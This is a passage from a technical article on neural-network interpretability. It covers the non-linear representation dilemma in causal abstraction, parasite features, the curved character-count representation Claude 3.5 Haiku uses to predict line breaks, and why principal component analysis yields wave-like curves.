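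A curve like this gets through the points by swinging wildly between them, so one remedy is to limit how sharply it may bend. A limit on curvature alone would still let separate stretches of the curve run side by side, almost touching. Setting a minimum reach prevents both problems. The reach of a set is the largest distance from it within which every point has a single nearest point on the set. A circle of radius 1 has a reach of 1, because its centre is equally far from all its points. A straight line has infinite reach. A figure of eight has a reach of zero, because some points arbitrarily close to the crossing are equally near to two strands. If a smooth curve's reach is at least τ, it never bends more tightly than a circle of radius τ, and separate stretches of it cannot form a bottleneck narrower than 2τ.

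A bound on reach makes a good fit informative because it limits how long a curve in a given space can be. If a curve with reach 0.1 lies inside a square with sides of length 1, each stretch of it occupies a strip 0.2 wide that no other stretch can enter, so the curve can be at most 7 long. The shortest path through 1,000 points scattered at random over the square is more than 20 long. So if a curve with that reach passes through 1,000 observed points, those points are not scattered at random. This is why some statistical tests of the manifold hypothesis depend on a bound on reach.

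In thousands of dimensions the bound excludes much less, because a gently bending curve can pass through thousands of unrelated points without coming near itself. A test on held-out data is then more useful. As with probes, though, new examples of the same values prove little, because even an arbitrary curve through the averages for the seven days of the week would do well on them. A harder test is to fit the curve without any Wednesdays and predict where Wednesday should be.

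### The non-linear representation dilemma

The same difficulty affects causal tests, which change the network's activations and observe what it does. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studies causal abstraction, a framework for testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. The algorithm has intermediate variables, such as whether two inputs are equal. A researcher looks for an alignment map φ, which is an invertible function that turns a layer's activations into new coordinates, some of which are supposed to hold one of these variables. To test the map, she swaps those coordinates between two inputs, as in the subspace swaps described earlier (where φ was a rotation), and converts the result back with φ⁻¹. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network's answer matches the one the algorithm would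 give after the same swap.

Sutter and colleagues proved that if φ can be any invertible function, any algorithm for a task can be perfectly aligned with any network, provided that five assumptions hold:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that would make the network give it.
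- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron and leave at least one spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof builds something like a lookup table. Countably many inputs can produce only countably many activations at a layer, while a single coordinate can take uncountably many values, so φ can be chosen to make each new coordinate identify the entire activation on its own. This is as extreme as digit packing, and it is possible for the same reason, that φ need not be continuous. A swap then creates a combination of coordinates that no real input produces. The algorithm determines the right answer for that combination, and by assumption some activations make the network give that answer. The proof defines φ⁻¹ to map the combination to one of those activations that is not already in use. The swap succeeds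 because the answer was built into φ, and the network need not resemble the algorithm beyond solving the same task.

Requiring continuity would rule out this φ, but it would not remove the problem. In a space of two or more dimensions, a smooth invertible map can carry any finite set of points to any other set of the same size, and researchers test only finitely many swaps. The alignment maps in Sutter and colleagues' experiments were reversible neural networks, which are continuous in both directions.

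One experiment tested Pythia models, a family of open language models, with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. Each sentence mentions two people, one of whom gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. The supposed variable is the order in which the names occur. Only the two largest models learned the task. With a non-linear map, however, the algorithm aligned perfectly with models of every size before training, when their weights were still random. The theorem doesn't cover this result, because the random networks can't do the task and so don't satisfy its last assumption. On a simpler task that involved comparing vectors, non-linear maps scored over 80% with random networks.

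Sutter and colleagues ran a more damaging experiment on a network whose algorithm they knew. They trained it to compute "(a and b) or (b and c)" and then tested it for both that algorithm and "b and (a or c)", which gives the same result by different steps. With linear maps, the true algorithm scored almost perfectly and the false one only about 75%. With non-linear maps, the difference almost vanished, so the test no longer showed which algorithm the network used.

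Researchers who use only linear maps may miss variables that a network encodes non-linearly, but those who allow unrestricted maps find whatever they are looking for.

### Limiting the map

The complexity of φ can be limited by allowing only linear maps, to which Sutter and colleagues agree the theorem does not apply, but this assumes an answer to how the network encodes its variables, which is often what the researcher wanted to find out. In the largest Pythia model, the scores of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own ability during training, while a sufficiently complex non-linear map scored almost perfectly throughout. Sutter and colleagues have an intuition that this favours linear representations but say they can't justify it formally.

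An intermediate limit is possible. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses linear maps that never lengthen a vector, so they cannot magnify a tiny difference between activations into a large one. Digit packing fails that condition badly. But researchers have no agreed scale for comparing different kinds of maps. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) argues that the complexity of an explanation depends partly on the person interpreting it. It proposes adding the complexity of describing how the model breaks down into parts to the complexity of interpreting those parts, and proves that the total is an upper bound on the length of the shortest description. Only the first term is objective. Researchers who used probes had the same argument years earlier, over how complex a probe could be before it learned the task itself, and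 never settled it.

Even linear maps can mislead. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine adding one neuron to a language model that is −1 when a sentence's subject is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. Nothing reads this neuron, so it has no effect on the output. Elsewhere in the same layer, a direction controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Let g and n be these two perpendicular directions, each of length 1, and swap activations along the diagonal direction v = (g + n)/√2. If the original sentence is about a man and the other is about a woman, and both subjects are singular, their activations differ by 2g in these two directions. The swap adds the part of this difference that lies along v, which is

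(2g · v)v = √2 · v = g + n.

The activation has moved one unit towards a plural verb. If that is far enough to change the output, replacing "man" with "woman" appears to change "is" to "are", although the model never uses gender to choose a verb, because the swap has connected two directions that the model keeps separate. The researchers found such parasite features in real models on two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. A smooth, linear description can therefore succeed under intervention and still be wrong about the computation.

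### Testing on new inputs

Another reply is to ask whether an alignment works on inputs unlike those used to find it. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new cases. Yet the maps that Sutter and Minder's team trained worked on sentences not used in training, even with random networks, which would not happen if the maps were only lookup tables.

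A further experiment partly explains the earlier success with random networks. The original training and test sentences were different but shared the same names. When the researchers used separate sets of names for training and testing, they could no longer find a working alignment for the random 410-million-parameter network. With the trained network, a non-linear map still scored perfectly and a linear map reasonably well. The earlier success therefore probably depended on familiar names, much as a curve through the averages for the seven days of the week can succeed on new sentences about the same days. This is encouraging because the stricter test separated the trained network from the random one without any limit on the map's complexity. However, the experiment covered only one task and one model size, and nobody has shown that the test would also separate two rival algorithms in a network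 that has learned the task.

Philosophers have had a version of this debate for decades. An early proposal held that a physical system carries out a computation if some mapping matches its states to the computation's states. Critics replied that such mappings are so easy to find that almost any system would count as carrying out almost any computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, connect this debate to neural networks and ask which mappings to allow. They argue that the question is best approached through generalisation and prediction, which would favour mappings that yield correct predictions about cases nobody has yet examined.

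Testing generalisation would not expose every parasite feature, though. The imaginary gender neuron responds to every new sentence about a man or a woman, so the swap would still work with new names and nouns. In that example, it is easier to compare the supposed algorithm's predictions with the unaltered model's output. After "the woman next to the counter", the algorithm predicts "are" but the model writes "is". This comparison does not help when the proposed algorithm gives all the right answers but computes them differently from the network.

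## How does a language model represent a count?

Source code, old emails and court rulings often limit the number of characters per line, and each line ends with the last word that fits. A language model that predicts such text therefore also has to predict the line breaks. Gurnee and colleagues investigated how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, does this. Their study, first published by Anthropic in October 2025, traces one curved representation from the layers that build it to the line-break decision that depends on it.

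Suppose the lines of a document are at most 50 characters long and the current line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters. Adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should break the line. If the atomic number were 50, the next word would be "tin", which would fit because it brings the line to only 46. A human reader can see how much room is left, but the model receives a list of tokens without their lengths, and the text doesn't state the line width. The model has to add up the lengths of the tokens, infer the width from earlier lines, and compare the remaining room with the length of a word it hasn't written yet.

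The researchers stripped the line breaks from varied prose and inserted new ones at the last word boundary within k characters, for every k from 15 to 150 in steps of five. By the third line of a text, Haiku predicted the breaks with high probability at all of these widths. The dataset also labels every token with its exact count, the number of characters since the last line break.

### Ten features and one curve

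Gurnee and colleagues started with a dictionary of 10 million features from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. They averaged each feature's strength at each character count and found ten features that rose and fell smoothly as the count increased. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. At most counts, two features are active together. The ranges get wider at higher counts, as they do for neurons that respond to numbers in animal brains.

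This overlap suggested a continuous curve. The researchers averaged Haiku's activation vectors at layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150 and applied principal component analysis to the 150 averages. Six components account for 95% of the variance. The averages form a twisting curve that looks like a helix in the first three components and follows a more complicated path in the other three. The intrinsic dimension is therefore one and the embedding dimension about six. The linear probe that predicted the count almost perfectly used only the curve's projection onto one direction.

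The 95% figure describes averages, which leave out any other differences between tokens with the same count. Classifiers that picked one of the 150 counts from a single activation were typically off by about 5 characters, so the activations for 42 characters overlap with those for 40 or 45. Counts are whole numbers, so the averages are 150 separate points, just as the weekdays are seven. But treating the representation as continuous takes much less guesswork for counts than for weekdays, because the gap between neighbouring counts is smaller than the scatter around each of them.

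### Why not a straight line?

A straight line could also represent a count, using only one dimension. The main problem is that neighbouring counts must be far enough apart to distinguish despite noise. On a line, the 150th count would be 149 such steps from the first, so some activation vectors would have to be very long. Transformers also rescale activation vectors before each layer uses them, which removes most of the information in a vector's length but keeps its direction. Seen from the origin, a straight line spans at most 180 degrees however long it is, so the directions of neighbouring counts would differ by at most about 1.2 degrees on average. A curve that winds through several dimensions can be much longer while all its points stay at a similar distance from the origin.

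At the other extreme, a model could give each count its own direction, perpendicular to all the others. This would use 150 dimensions for one number. It would also place 42 as far from 43 as from 142, so an estimate off by one would be no closer to the truth than one off by 100.

A curve in a few dimensions is a compromise between the two. For simplicity, place the counts on a loop and give each one an angle θ and the position

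v(θ) = (cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ, cos 3θ, sin 3θ)/√3.

This is a curve in six dimensions on which every vector has length 1. The similarity of two vectors whose angles differ by Δ is their dot product, (cos Δ + cos 2Δ + cos 3Δ)/3. It falls from 1 to 0 by the time Δ reaches 45 degrees, whereas on an ordinary circle it would still be 0.71. Neighbouring counts are also 2.2 times as far apart as on a circle of the same radius. Beyond 45 degrees, the similarity drops to about −0.44 near 74 degrees, climbs back to zero at 120 degrees and later falls again.

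Gurnee and colleagues found that in Haiku, the vectors for nearby counts are similar, those for somewhat more distant counts point in partly opposite directions, and those for still more distant counts are similar again. They call this alternation "ringing" and the accompanying bends in the curve "ripples". In their view, a rippled curve is the best trade-off between using few dimensions and keeping different counts distinguishable.

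They support this with a simple physical model of 100 points confined to the surface of a sphere in six-dimensional space. The points form a sequence that closes into a ring. Each point is attracted to the six points on either side of it and repelled by all the others. The points settle into a rippled curve with the same alternating similarities. The curve bends more when the space has more dimensions or when each point is attracted to fewer neighbours. In three dimensions it resembles the seam of a baseball, the shape that Modell and colleagues also found for colours, dates and years.

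Nothing in the simulation is specific to line breaking, so we can infer little from ripples alone about what a network uses a curve for. In Haiku's curve, a single linear map can move every count along the curve by the same amount. Curves built from sines and cosines, like v(θ), share this property, but the simulated curves don't. Waves of this kind explain at most 10% less of the variance in Haiku's curve than the same number of principal components, although similar waves also appear for much more general reasons.

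### From token lengths to a line break

Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, do most of the counting. A head computes a query vector for the current token and a key vector for that token and each earlier one. The larger the dot product of a token's key with the query, the larger the share of attention that token gets, and the more information the head takes from it. The shares add up to 1.

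The token embeddings encode the length of each token, and several heads in the first layer help add these lengths up. These heads attend to the last line break by default and shift their attention to ordinary tokens as the line grows, so the share left on the line break indicates roughly how many tokens have passed. One head attends to the line break for about the first four tokens, during which it pushes the estimate towards 5 to 20 characters. All of its attention has moved away after about eight tokens, and it then pushes the estimate towards 40, because tokens average roughly five characters each. It adjusts this estimate upwards if the tokens it attends to are long and downwards if they are short.

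The output of each of these heads lies almost along a straight line in activation space. But the heads switch at different points in the text line, so their sum bends, just as a path of short straight segments in different directions can approximate a curve. The outputs of five heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and using eleven heads across the first two layers raises this to 0.97.

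On line-break tokens, Haiku represents the length of the line that has just ended, using a similar curve. Gurnee and colleagues found that it compares the current count with the line width using boundary heads, which are attention heads whose query and key matrices rotate one curve against the other. Before this rotation, the cosine similarity between count vectors and width vectors never exceeds about 0.25. Afterwards it is close to 1 when the count is slightly below the width, so the head attends strongly to the previous line break as the end of the line approaches. A randomly chosen head from the same layer shows almost no such pattern.

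A circle shows why this works at any width. Put the count i at angle ωi and the width k at angle ωk, where ω is a fixed angle per character. If a head rotates the count forward by ε characters, the dot product is

cos(ω(k − i − ε)),

which is largest when exactly ε characters remain. If the count and the width were single numbers, a dot product could only multiply them. With 45 characters on a 50-character line the product is 2,250, but with 30 characters on a 150-character line it is 4,500, although far more room remains. Gurnee and colleagues give this as a second reason for the extra dimensions. It is weaker than the argument about resolution, because it rules out only strictly one-dimensional codes. Adding a constant coordinate would be enough to compute the difference, since (i, 1) · (−1, k) = k − i.

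One boundary head is not precise enough to represent the number of characters remaining. The first one the researchers examined gives similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters left. They predicted that other heads must distinguish the counts this one cannot, and they found two more in the same layer with different offsets. Each head is most sensitive over a different range of remaining characters. Together, their outputs form an evenly spaced curve for the number of characters remaining, and two components capture 92% of its variance.

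The last step is to compare the room r left on the line with the length ℓ of the likely next word. Near the end of the network, Haiku represents these in almost perpendicular subspaces. If r were stored along a unit vector a and ℓ along a perpendicular unit vector b, the combined activation would be ra + ℓb. Its dot product with b − a is ℓ − r, which is positive exactly when the word doesn't fit. A flat boundary therefore separates the cases that need a line break from those that don't.

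The real curves bend moderately, but a flat boundary in three dimensions still works well. Given a random place where the line should break and a random place where it shouldn't, the boundary ranked them correctly 91% of the time. Some errors occur because Haiku sometimes guesses the next word wrong. The researchers think words made of several tokens must require another mechanism, which they haven't found.

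### Interventions and illusions

Gurnee and colleagues changed the activations directly to test whether the network uses the curve or merely produces it as a by-product. When they deleted the count subspace at one early layer, Haiku's predictions became much worse where the next token was a line break, but hardly changed elsewhere. They compared this with deleting random subspaces of the same size. If other concepts shared these dimensions through superposition, deleting the count subspace should have damaged other predictions too.

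They then tried to change the count that Haiku uses in the example about aluminum. If μ₄₂ is the average activation for 42 characters and μ_c is the average for some other count c, they replaced the activation a with

a − μ₄₂ + μ_c.

They did this in three adjacent early layers and made a matching change at the previous token. By varying c, they could change whether Haiku broke the line, even when they changed only the part of the activation inside the six-dimensional subspace. A similar intervention on the two dimensions for the remaining characters also controlled the prediction.

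These interventions show that the subspaces carry the count, but they provide less evidence about the curve. Like the weekday swaps described earlier, they use only measured values, so they don't test the path between the 150 points. The published demonstration also uses a single prompt, although the deletion covered the wider dataset.

The researchers also ran a different kind of test, using what they call visual illusions. Some of the heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one also attend to the characters "@@". In listings of changes to computer code, "@@" is a delimiter after which it could make sense to restart the count. The researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum example without changing the line's length. The heads attended to it, and the insertion disrupted Haiku's prediction of a line break.

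They repeated this with 180 two-character strings. Haiku originally gave the line break a probability of 0.79, and most strings reduced it only moderately. A few, mostly ones common in code, reduced it sharply. The effect tended to be larger for strings that drew more attention away from the line breaks. Inserting "@@" also misled Haiku when the prompt explicitly asked which of two lines was shorter.

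This is good evidence for the proposed mechanism, because the researchers used the mechanism to predict a failure on an unusual input. But it doesn't support the curve over the ten separate features, since misdirected attention would corrupt the count under either description.

### The count in other models

Haiku's weights are not public, but others have looked for the same curve in open models. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) averaged activations by count in seven of them. In six, three principal components captured 94–98% of the variance, compared with 79% in GPT-2. GPT-2 models were also poor at predicting line breaks. Even the largest, GPT-2 XL, got only about 20% right, while the much smaller Pythia-410m got 64%. T-Tech suspects that accuracy depends more on how much line-wrapped text a model saw in training than on its size.

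In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) found the comparison of two curves in another model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. When the model writes a sentence with a specified number of words, three attention heads, each strongest over a different part of the sentence, track how much remains. The model uses the same heads to predict the end of a string when all earlier strings in the text had the same length, and in that task the curves for the current position and the target length align as they do in Haiku. Two of the three researchers had worked on the original study, so this is not a fully independent confirmation, but it does involve a different company's model.

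Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, tested how much the curve matters in Llama-3.1-8B. Deleting the top three components of the averages increased the typical error on 150-character lines from 7.6 to 22.5 characters, while deleting random dimensions had no effect. The team also saw a helix in three other directions, which they had found with probes, but deleting those directions made little difference on lines of up to 150 characters.

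Todd and colleagues also trained a small add-on to move the model's activations towards a perfect helix, without rewarding it for correct line breaks. The average error fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters. Training towards evenly spaced points on a straight line reduced it to 8.4, so most of the benefit came from a cleaner count and only a little from the helical shape. When the team copied just the three helix coordinates from the improved model into the original one, the error fell only to 12.9, so most of the improvement depended on changes outside the three coordinates the training targeted.

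The length of the helix's turn may partly reflect the range of counts that the researchers chose. Both teams found that in the strongest models the helix makes one full turn about every 155 characters, and both had fitted it to lines of up to 150. When Todd and colleagues extended the range to 300 characters, the curve did not make a second turn within the three probe coordinates, and the share of variance across individual tokens that an ideal helix captured there fell from 69% to 18%.

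### The complexity tax

In Haiku, the ten features and the curve describe nearly the same thing. If the feature for 35–55 characters is strongly active and the one for 45–65 is weakly active, the count is probably a little under 50, so the feature strengths act as local coordinates on the curve. Rebuilding the activations from the ten features alone gives almost the same 150 averages, though the curve through them has slight kinks near the features' directions.

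The match isn't exact, because some features respond to more than the count. Gurnee and colleagues found three features that are active at roughly the same counts, but one is active on lines of any width, another mainly on wide lines, and the third mainly near the end of a line. A curve with the count as its only coordinate leaves out these differences. But dictionaries of different sizes divided the counts into very similar ranges, which suggests that the division into features is not arbitrary.

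The two descriptions differ much more in how complicated they make the computation. With ten features for the count and, say, ten for the line width, describing one boundary head could require up to 100 separate interactions. The head performs just one rotation when described in terms of the curves. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra complexity of the feature description a "complexity tax". They don't claim that the features are wrong, and they consider any true and understandable description an achievement, but they think researchers who stop there will understand the model in a needlessly complicated way. Curves are one way to reduce this complexity, and Gurnee and colleagues suggest that hierarchies of features or large-scale patterns in the weights might also reduce it.

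Features were still essential to finding the curve. The researchers first tried using only probes and interventions, and made little progress. They didn't know that the count and the line width were separate variables, didn't expect the width to appear only on line-break tokens, and began by looking for straight lines. The features helped them identify the right variables, but dozens of features seemed vaguely related to line breaks until tests on the artificial dataset revealed their roles.

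The researchers admit that this took a lot of work and call the result "an existence proof more than a general recipe". They could average activations by count only because they knew the count for every token. The supervised method in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) still needs a known variable, although Bhalla and colleagues have since grouped features into candidate manifolds without labels. Line breaking may also be unusually favourable because it is common in training data and Haiku does it well. The study leaves open how Haiku handles uncertainty about the count, combines the widths of several earlier lines or adapts when the width changes. For the parts of the task that involve meaning, such as choosing "aluminum" as the next word, the researchers used only features.

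## Why do smooth curves appear, and could they be artefacts?

Representations of weekdays, twentieth-century years and, in Haiku, character counts all lie on curves that look like combinations of waves, although they come from different models and tasks. This is largely because principal component analysis (PCA) returns sine and cosine waves when the similarity of two values depends only on the distance between them. A plot of such a curve is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

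### Why seven weekdays form a circle

Suppose the days of the week are numbered from 0 to 6, and the dot product of two days' activation vectors is s₀ = 1 for the same day, s₁ = 0.5 for neighbours, s₂ = 0.25 for days two apart and s₃ = 0.125 for days three apart. The week wraps around, so no two days are more than three apart. These similarities form a seven-by-seven matrix, S. An eigenvector of S is a nonzero list of seven numbers that S only multiplies by a constant, the eigenvalue. PCA subtracts the average vector and then in effect finds these eigenvectors. Each one, scaled to a length equal to the square root of its eigenvalue, gives the positions of the seven days along one component.

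Take the list whose entry for day j is cos(2πkj/7), a wave that repeats k times a week. Multiplying it by S gives, for day i,

s₀ cos(2πki/7) + Σₘ sₘ [cos(2πk(i + m)/7) + cos(2πk(i − m)/7)],

where m runs from 1 to 3. Since cos(a + b) + cos(a − b) = 2 cos a cos b, every term contains the factor cos(2πki/7). The result is the original wave multiplied by

λₖ = s₀ + 2s₁ cos(2πk/7) + 2s₂ cos(4πk/7) + 2s₃ cos(6πk/7).

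So the cosine wave is an eigenvector, and by the same argument so is the sine wave, with the same eigenvalue. The wave with k = 0 is constant and disappears when PCA subtracts the average. The other eigenvalues are about 1.29 for k = 1, 0.48 for k = 2 and 0.36 for k = 3. Since k = 1 has the largest eigenvalue, the first two components are the cosine and sine that repeat once a week. They put day j at 0.61 · (cos 2πj/7, sin 2πj/7), so the seven days lie on a circle.

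Any other similarities that fall with each extra day of distance would also give a circle, because λ₁ is then the largest. But in this example the circle contains only 61% of the variance, and the faster waves contain the rest. The plot therefore makes the week look much more orderly than it is in the full space, where days three apart are only 1.32 times as far from each other as neighbours are, compared with 2.25 times on the plotted circle.

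An ordered concept such as years has two ends instead of wrapping around, so the waves no longer fit a whole number of times. If similarity falls slowly across the range, the leading component is close to half a wave, rising from one end to the other, and the next is close to a full wave, high at both ends and low in the middle. With position x running from −1 to 1, these are sin(πx/2) and −cos(πx). Since −cos(πx) = 2 sin²(πx/2) − 1, plotting one against the other gives a parabola, an arch that statisticians call the horseshoe effect. The U-shaped arrangement of the numbers from 0 to 100 looks like this arch. Faster waves in the later components add ripples.

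### Similarity from word statistics

The derivation doesn't say why similarity should depend on distance in the first place. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace it to the text that models learn from. Their theory concerns word embeddings such as word2vec, which give each word one fixed vector based only on how often it occurs near other words. If Pᵢⱼ is the probability that words i and j occur together, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are their separate probabilities, what matters is approximately

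log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ),

which is positive when the two words meet more often than chance. Earlier work by some of the same researchers had shown that word2vec in effect learns the leading eigenvectors of the table of these values. So if January and March meet as often, relative to chance, as June and August, and likewise for every other gap, the months should form a circle.

The proofs also assume that the words are evenly spaced, that the embedding has enough dimensions and that the table has no negative eigenvalues. The last assumption is far from true for real text, since the Wikipedia table has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. Karkada and colleagues think this is why their predictions are usually wrong about the absolute size of the waves, although the predicted relative sizes and frequencies seem to be correct.

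They tested the theory on 2.72 billion words from English Wikipedia. For months and for the years from 1700 to 2020, the similarity fell roughly exponentially with distance. An exponential has one decay rate, which they estimated from the text, and the theory then gave the whole curve. This curve closely resembled those in their word embeddings and in Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google.

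The departures from the theory are also informative. "May" is out of place among the word embeddings because of its other meaning, so the researchers left it out when computing the components, but Gemma can use context to identify it as a month. The curve of years has kinks at the two world wars, which many Wikipedia articles cover. The proofs apply only to word embeddings, however, so for transformers the only evidence is that the pictures match.

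In a more demanding experiment, Karkada and colleagues erased all information about how often months occur near each other by setting every pair of months to the chance level. The months still formed a circle in the right order in 1,000-dimensional embeddings of 25,000 words, because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite, so each month's place in the year can be inferred from the other words that occur near it. Adding ten strongly seasonal words to the twelve months was enough to recover the circle, but adding the number words from "one" to "seventeen" was not. The 144 entries for pairs of months matter less as the number of seasonal words grows.

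On this account, the circle reflects the seasons' effect on much of the vocabulary, and a model could learn it before any layer used it. The theory is harder to apply to Haiku's character counts, because the model has to compute a count, which is not a word that occurs near other words.

The same waves explain why linear probes can read dates and places so well. A probe can add waves of different frequencies to approximate a straight line, and Karkada and colleagues prove that its error shrinks as it uses more of them. For many evenly spaced values on a loop, the first pair of waves, which forms the circle, gives an R² of 0.61. Adding a second pair raises it to 0.76, and a third to 0.83. A good linear fit can therefore depend on the ripples that make the curve non-linear.

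### Distance along the curve

Modell and colleagues start from the concept instead of the text. They treat it as a set of values with distances between them, such as the dates of the year and the number of days from one to another. In addition to the continuous map described earlier, they assume that for nearby values the cosine similarity of the representations is a smooth, decreasing function g of the squared distance d². The representations have length 1, so the squared straight-line distance between two of them is 2 − 2g(d²). For small d, g(d²) is close to 1 + g′(0)d², which makes the distance itself about

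√(−2g′(0)) · d.

Adding up many small steps gives their theorem, that lengths along the curve are proportional to lengths in the concept.

To test this, the researchers measured distances along the curve with the same kind of nearest-neighbour links they had used to check the order of the years. For dates in an OpenAI text-embedding model, these distances had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of days between the dates. The evidence for colours was weaker. For the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 small, the prediction failed because recent years were too far apart. When the researchers replaced each year with log(2019 − year), based on GPT-2's release in 2019, the correlation rose to 0.99. On that scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901.

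A logarithmic memory for dates is plausible, but they chose the logarithmic scale after the obvious one had failed. Any curve that has a length and keeps the years in order will have proportional distances under some scale, so the theorem gets a real test only when the distances are fixed in advance. They also usually had to discard most of the components before the distances matched, and the discarded components often had clear structure of their own.

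The two theories differ on smoothness, and a smooth parameterisation requires more than a continuous curve. Under Modell and colleagues' assumption, halving the gap between two close values halves the distance between their representations. Under an exponential similarity, the squared distance is proportional to 1 − exp(−d/σ), where d is the gap and σ sets the rate of decay. For small d this is about d/σ, so the distance grows with the square root of the gap, and halving the gap reduces the distance by only about 29%. A path through the representations of more and more closely spaced values would then grow longer without limit, and the resulting curve would be continuous but have no definite direction anywhere.

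In practice, a model has a limited number of dimensions, which removes the fastest waves and smooths the curve, and text contains a limited number of names for dates. But the nearest-neighbour test couldn't distinguish a smooth curve from a jagged one for evenly spaced dates. If similarity depends only on how far apart two dates are, every link spanning a given number of days has the same length, so the total length grows in proportion to the number of days in both cases.

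### Waves from a random walk

Finding waves is not much of a discovery if ordinary similarity between neighbours is enough to produce them. Neuroscientists have faced this objection too. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) discusses Shinn's demonstration that PCA produces oscillations from signals that contain none, provided the signals are smooth or are shifted copies of one another. To illustrate how little the components can reveal, the paper also presents three data sets with identical components: an even cloud, a few separate clusters and the outline of a dinosaur.

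PCA can also make a random walk look like a smooth curve. In a space of thousands of dimensions, steps of equal length in random directions are nearly at right angles to one another, so the squared distance between two points on the walk is roughly proportional to the number of steps between them. Because this distance depends only on the separation, PCA again returns waves, starting with half a wave and then a full one. Component k accounts for about 6/(π²k²) of the variance, which is 61% for the first, 15% for the second and 7% for the third. A plot of these three components shows a smooth, twisting curve, although the walk itself turns by about a right angle at every step.

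As a baseline, three components capture about 83% of the variance of a long random walk, and six capture about 91%. The 95% that six components captured in Haiku's average count vectors is only about 4 percentage points higher. The open models in which three components captured 94–98% are well above the baseline, and GPT-2, at 79%, is below it.

Neighbouring points on a random walk are close together, as are the activations for neighbouring weekdays. PCA cannot create this property, so if the activations for different years were unrelated to the calendar, the plot would not put them in order. An arch or circle is therefore good evidence that similar values have similar activations. It is weak evidence that the underlying path is smooth or occupies only a few dimensions, and no evidence that the network uses the waves.

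### What averaging removes

Many of the clearest plots show activations averaged over prompts, and averaging shrinks any variation that is independent of the value being plotted. Suppose a curve accounts for 10% of the variance of individual activations. If a researcher averages 900 independent prompts for each value, the unrelated variance falls by a factor of 900, and the curve accounts for 99% of the remaining variance. But the network computes with individual activations, where the curve still accounts for only 10%.

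Averaging can even create a continuum where none exists. A model might put every mention of a temperature into one of two tight clusters, "cold" or "hot", depending on the context. If the share of mentions in the hot cluster rises steadily between 0 and 30 degrees, the average for each temperature will move smoothly along the line between the clusters, although no individual activation lies there. With a third cluster for "mild", the averages could bend into an arc. Checking for this requires individual activations. Haiku's counts do reasonably well on this check, because classifiers could estimate the count fairly closely from a single activation, which would not be possible if the activations fell into only a few clusters. Karkada and colleagues avoided the problem in Gemma by using one prompt for each value.

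### Competing shapes

PCA leaves the researcher to recognise a shape in the components. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, start with the shape instead. For each pair of labels yᵢ and yⱼ, a proposed shape gives an ideal distance d(yᵢ, yⱼ). For a circle this is the length of the straight line between the two positions on it. For clusters it is 0 if the labels are the same and 1 otherwise. The method then learns a linear projection W of the activations that minimises

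Σ (‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² − d(yᵢ, yⱼ)²)²

over all pairs. The score, called stress, is the squared error in the distances between held-out points, as a share of the total squared ideal distance.

Tiblias and colleagues compared seven shapes: a line, a semicircle, logarithmic versions of both, two kinds of circle, and clusters. They used prompts about three people doing something at different times, followed by a question about one of them. In most of the models they tested, dates fitted a circle best when the question was about order. When the question was who was born in spring, the dates at the end of the same kind of prompt fitted clusters best. Lengths of time fitted a logarithmic line, but the researchers warn that their examples were spaced roughly logarithmically. The shape thus depends on the question as well as the concept, so a circle found with one prompt may not be how the model represents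 dates in general.

They also shuffled the labels to check whether the projection could force activations into a shape. On a task with two variables, a starting date and a duration, fitting a flat sheet left a stress of 7–11% in three small models with the true labels and about 60% with shuffled ones. This difference rules out simple overfitting. But shuffling also destroys the similarity between neighbouring values, and that similarity alone is enough to produce waves, so the control can't show that one particular shape is right.

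Comparing shapes is the better test for that, and the results were often close. For cities around the world, a sphere had the lowest stress in all three small models, at 10–12%, but the best alternative was at 12–14%. Cross-validation left ties in several tasks, which the researchers broke by resampling the data 500 times and testing whether the rankings differed. Resampling the same data often enough can make a tiny difference statistically significant, so a clear winner on this test may be only a slightly better description. A curve made of many waves would also be expected to produce near-ties, because one projection of it gives a circle and another gives something close to a line. Tiblias and colleagues consider the possibility that models hold several equally valid shapes at once.

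The shapes seem to be related to something the models use. Adding noise to the subspace that contained the shape reduced accuracy, while the same noise in a random subspace of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. This shows that the subspace matters, but not whether its shape does. Models from the Qwen and Gemma families formed much the same shapes as the Llama models, but only the Llama models answered the questions better than chance. This fits the idea that the statistics of text can produce curves that a model can't reason with.

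### Learning the curve from single activations

*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* describes another way to avoid relying on PCA. Its Manifold Probe is a linear probe that also searches for the best target, instead of using a fixed one such as the year z. It looks for a function f₁(z) that a linear function of the activation can predict as accurately as possible, then for another function f₂(z) that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. A second regression finds the direction uₖ in which the activations move as each function changes, and the estimated curve is

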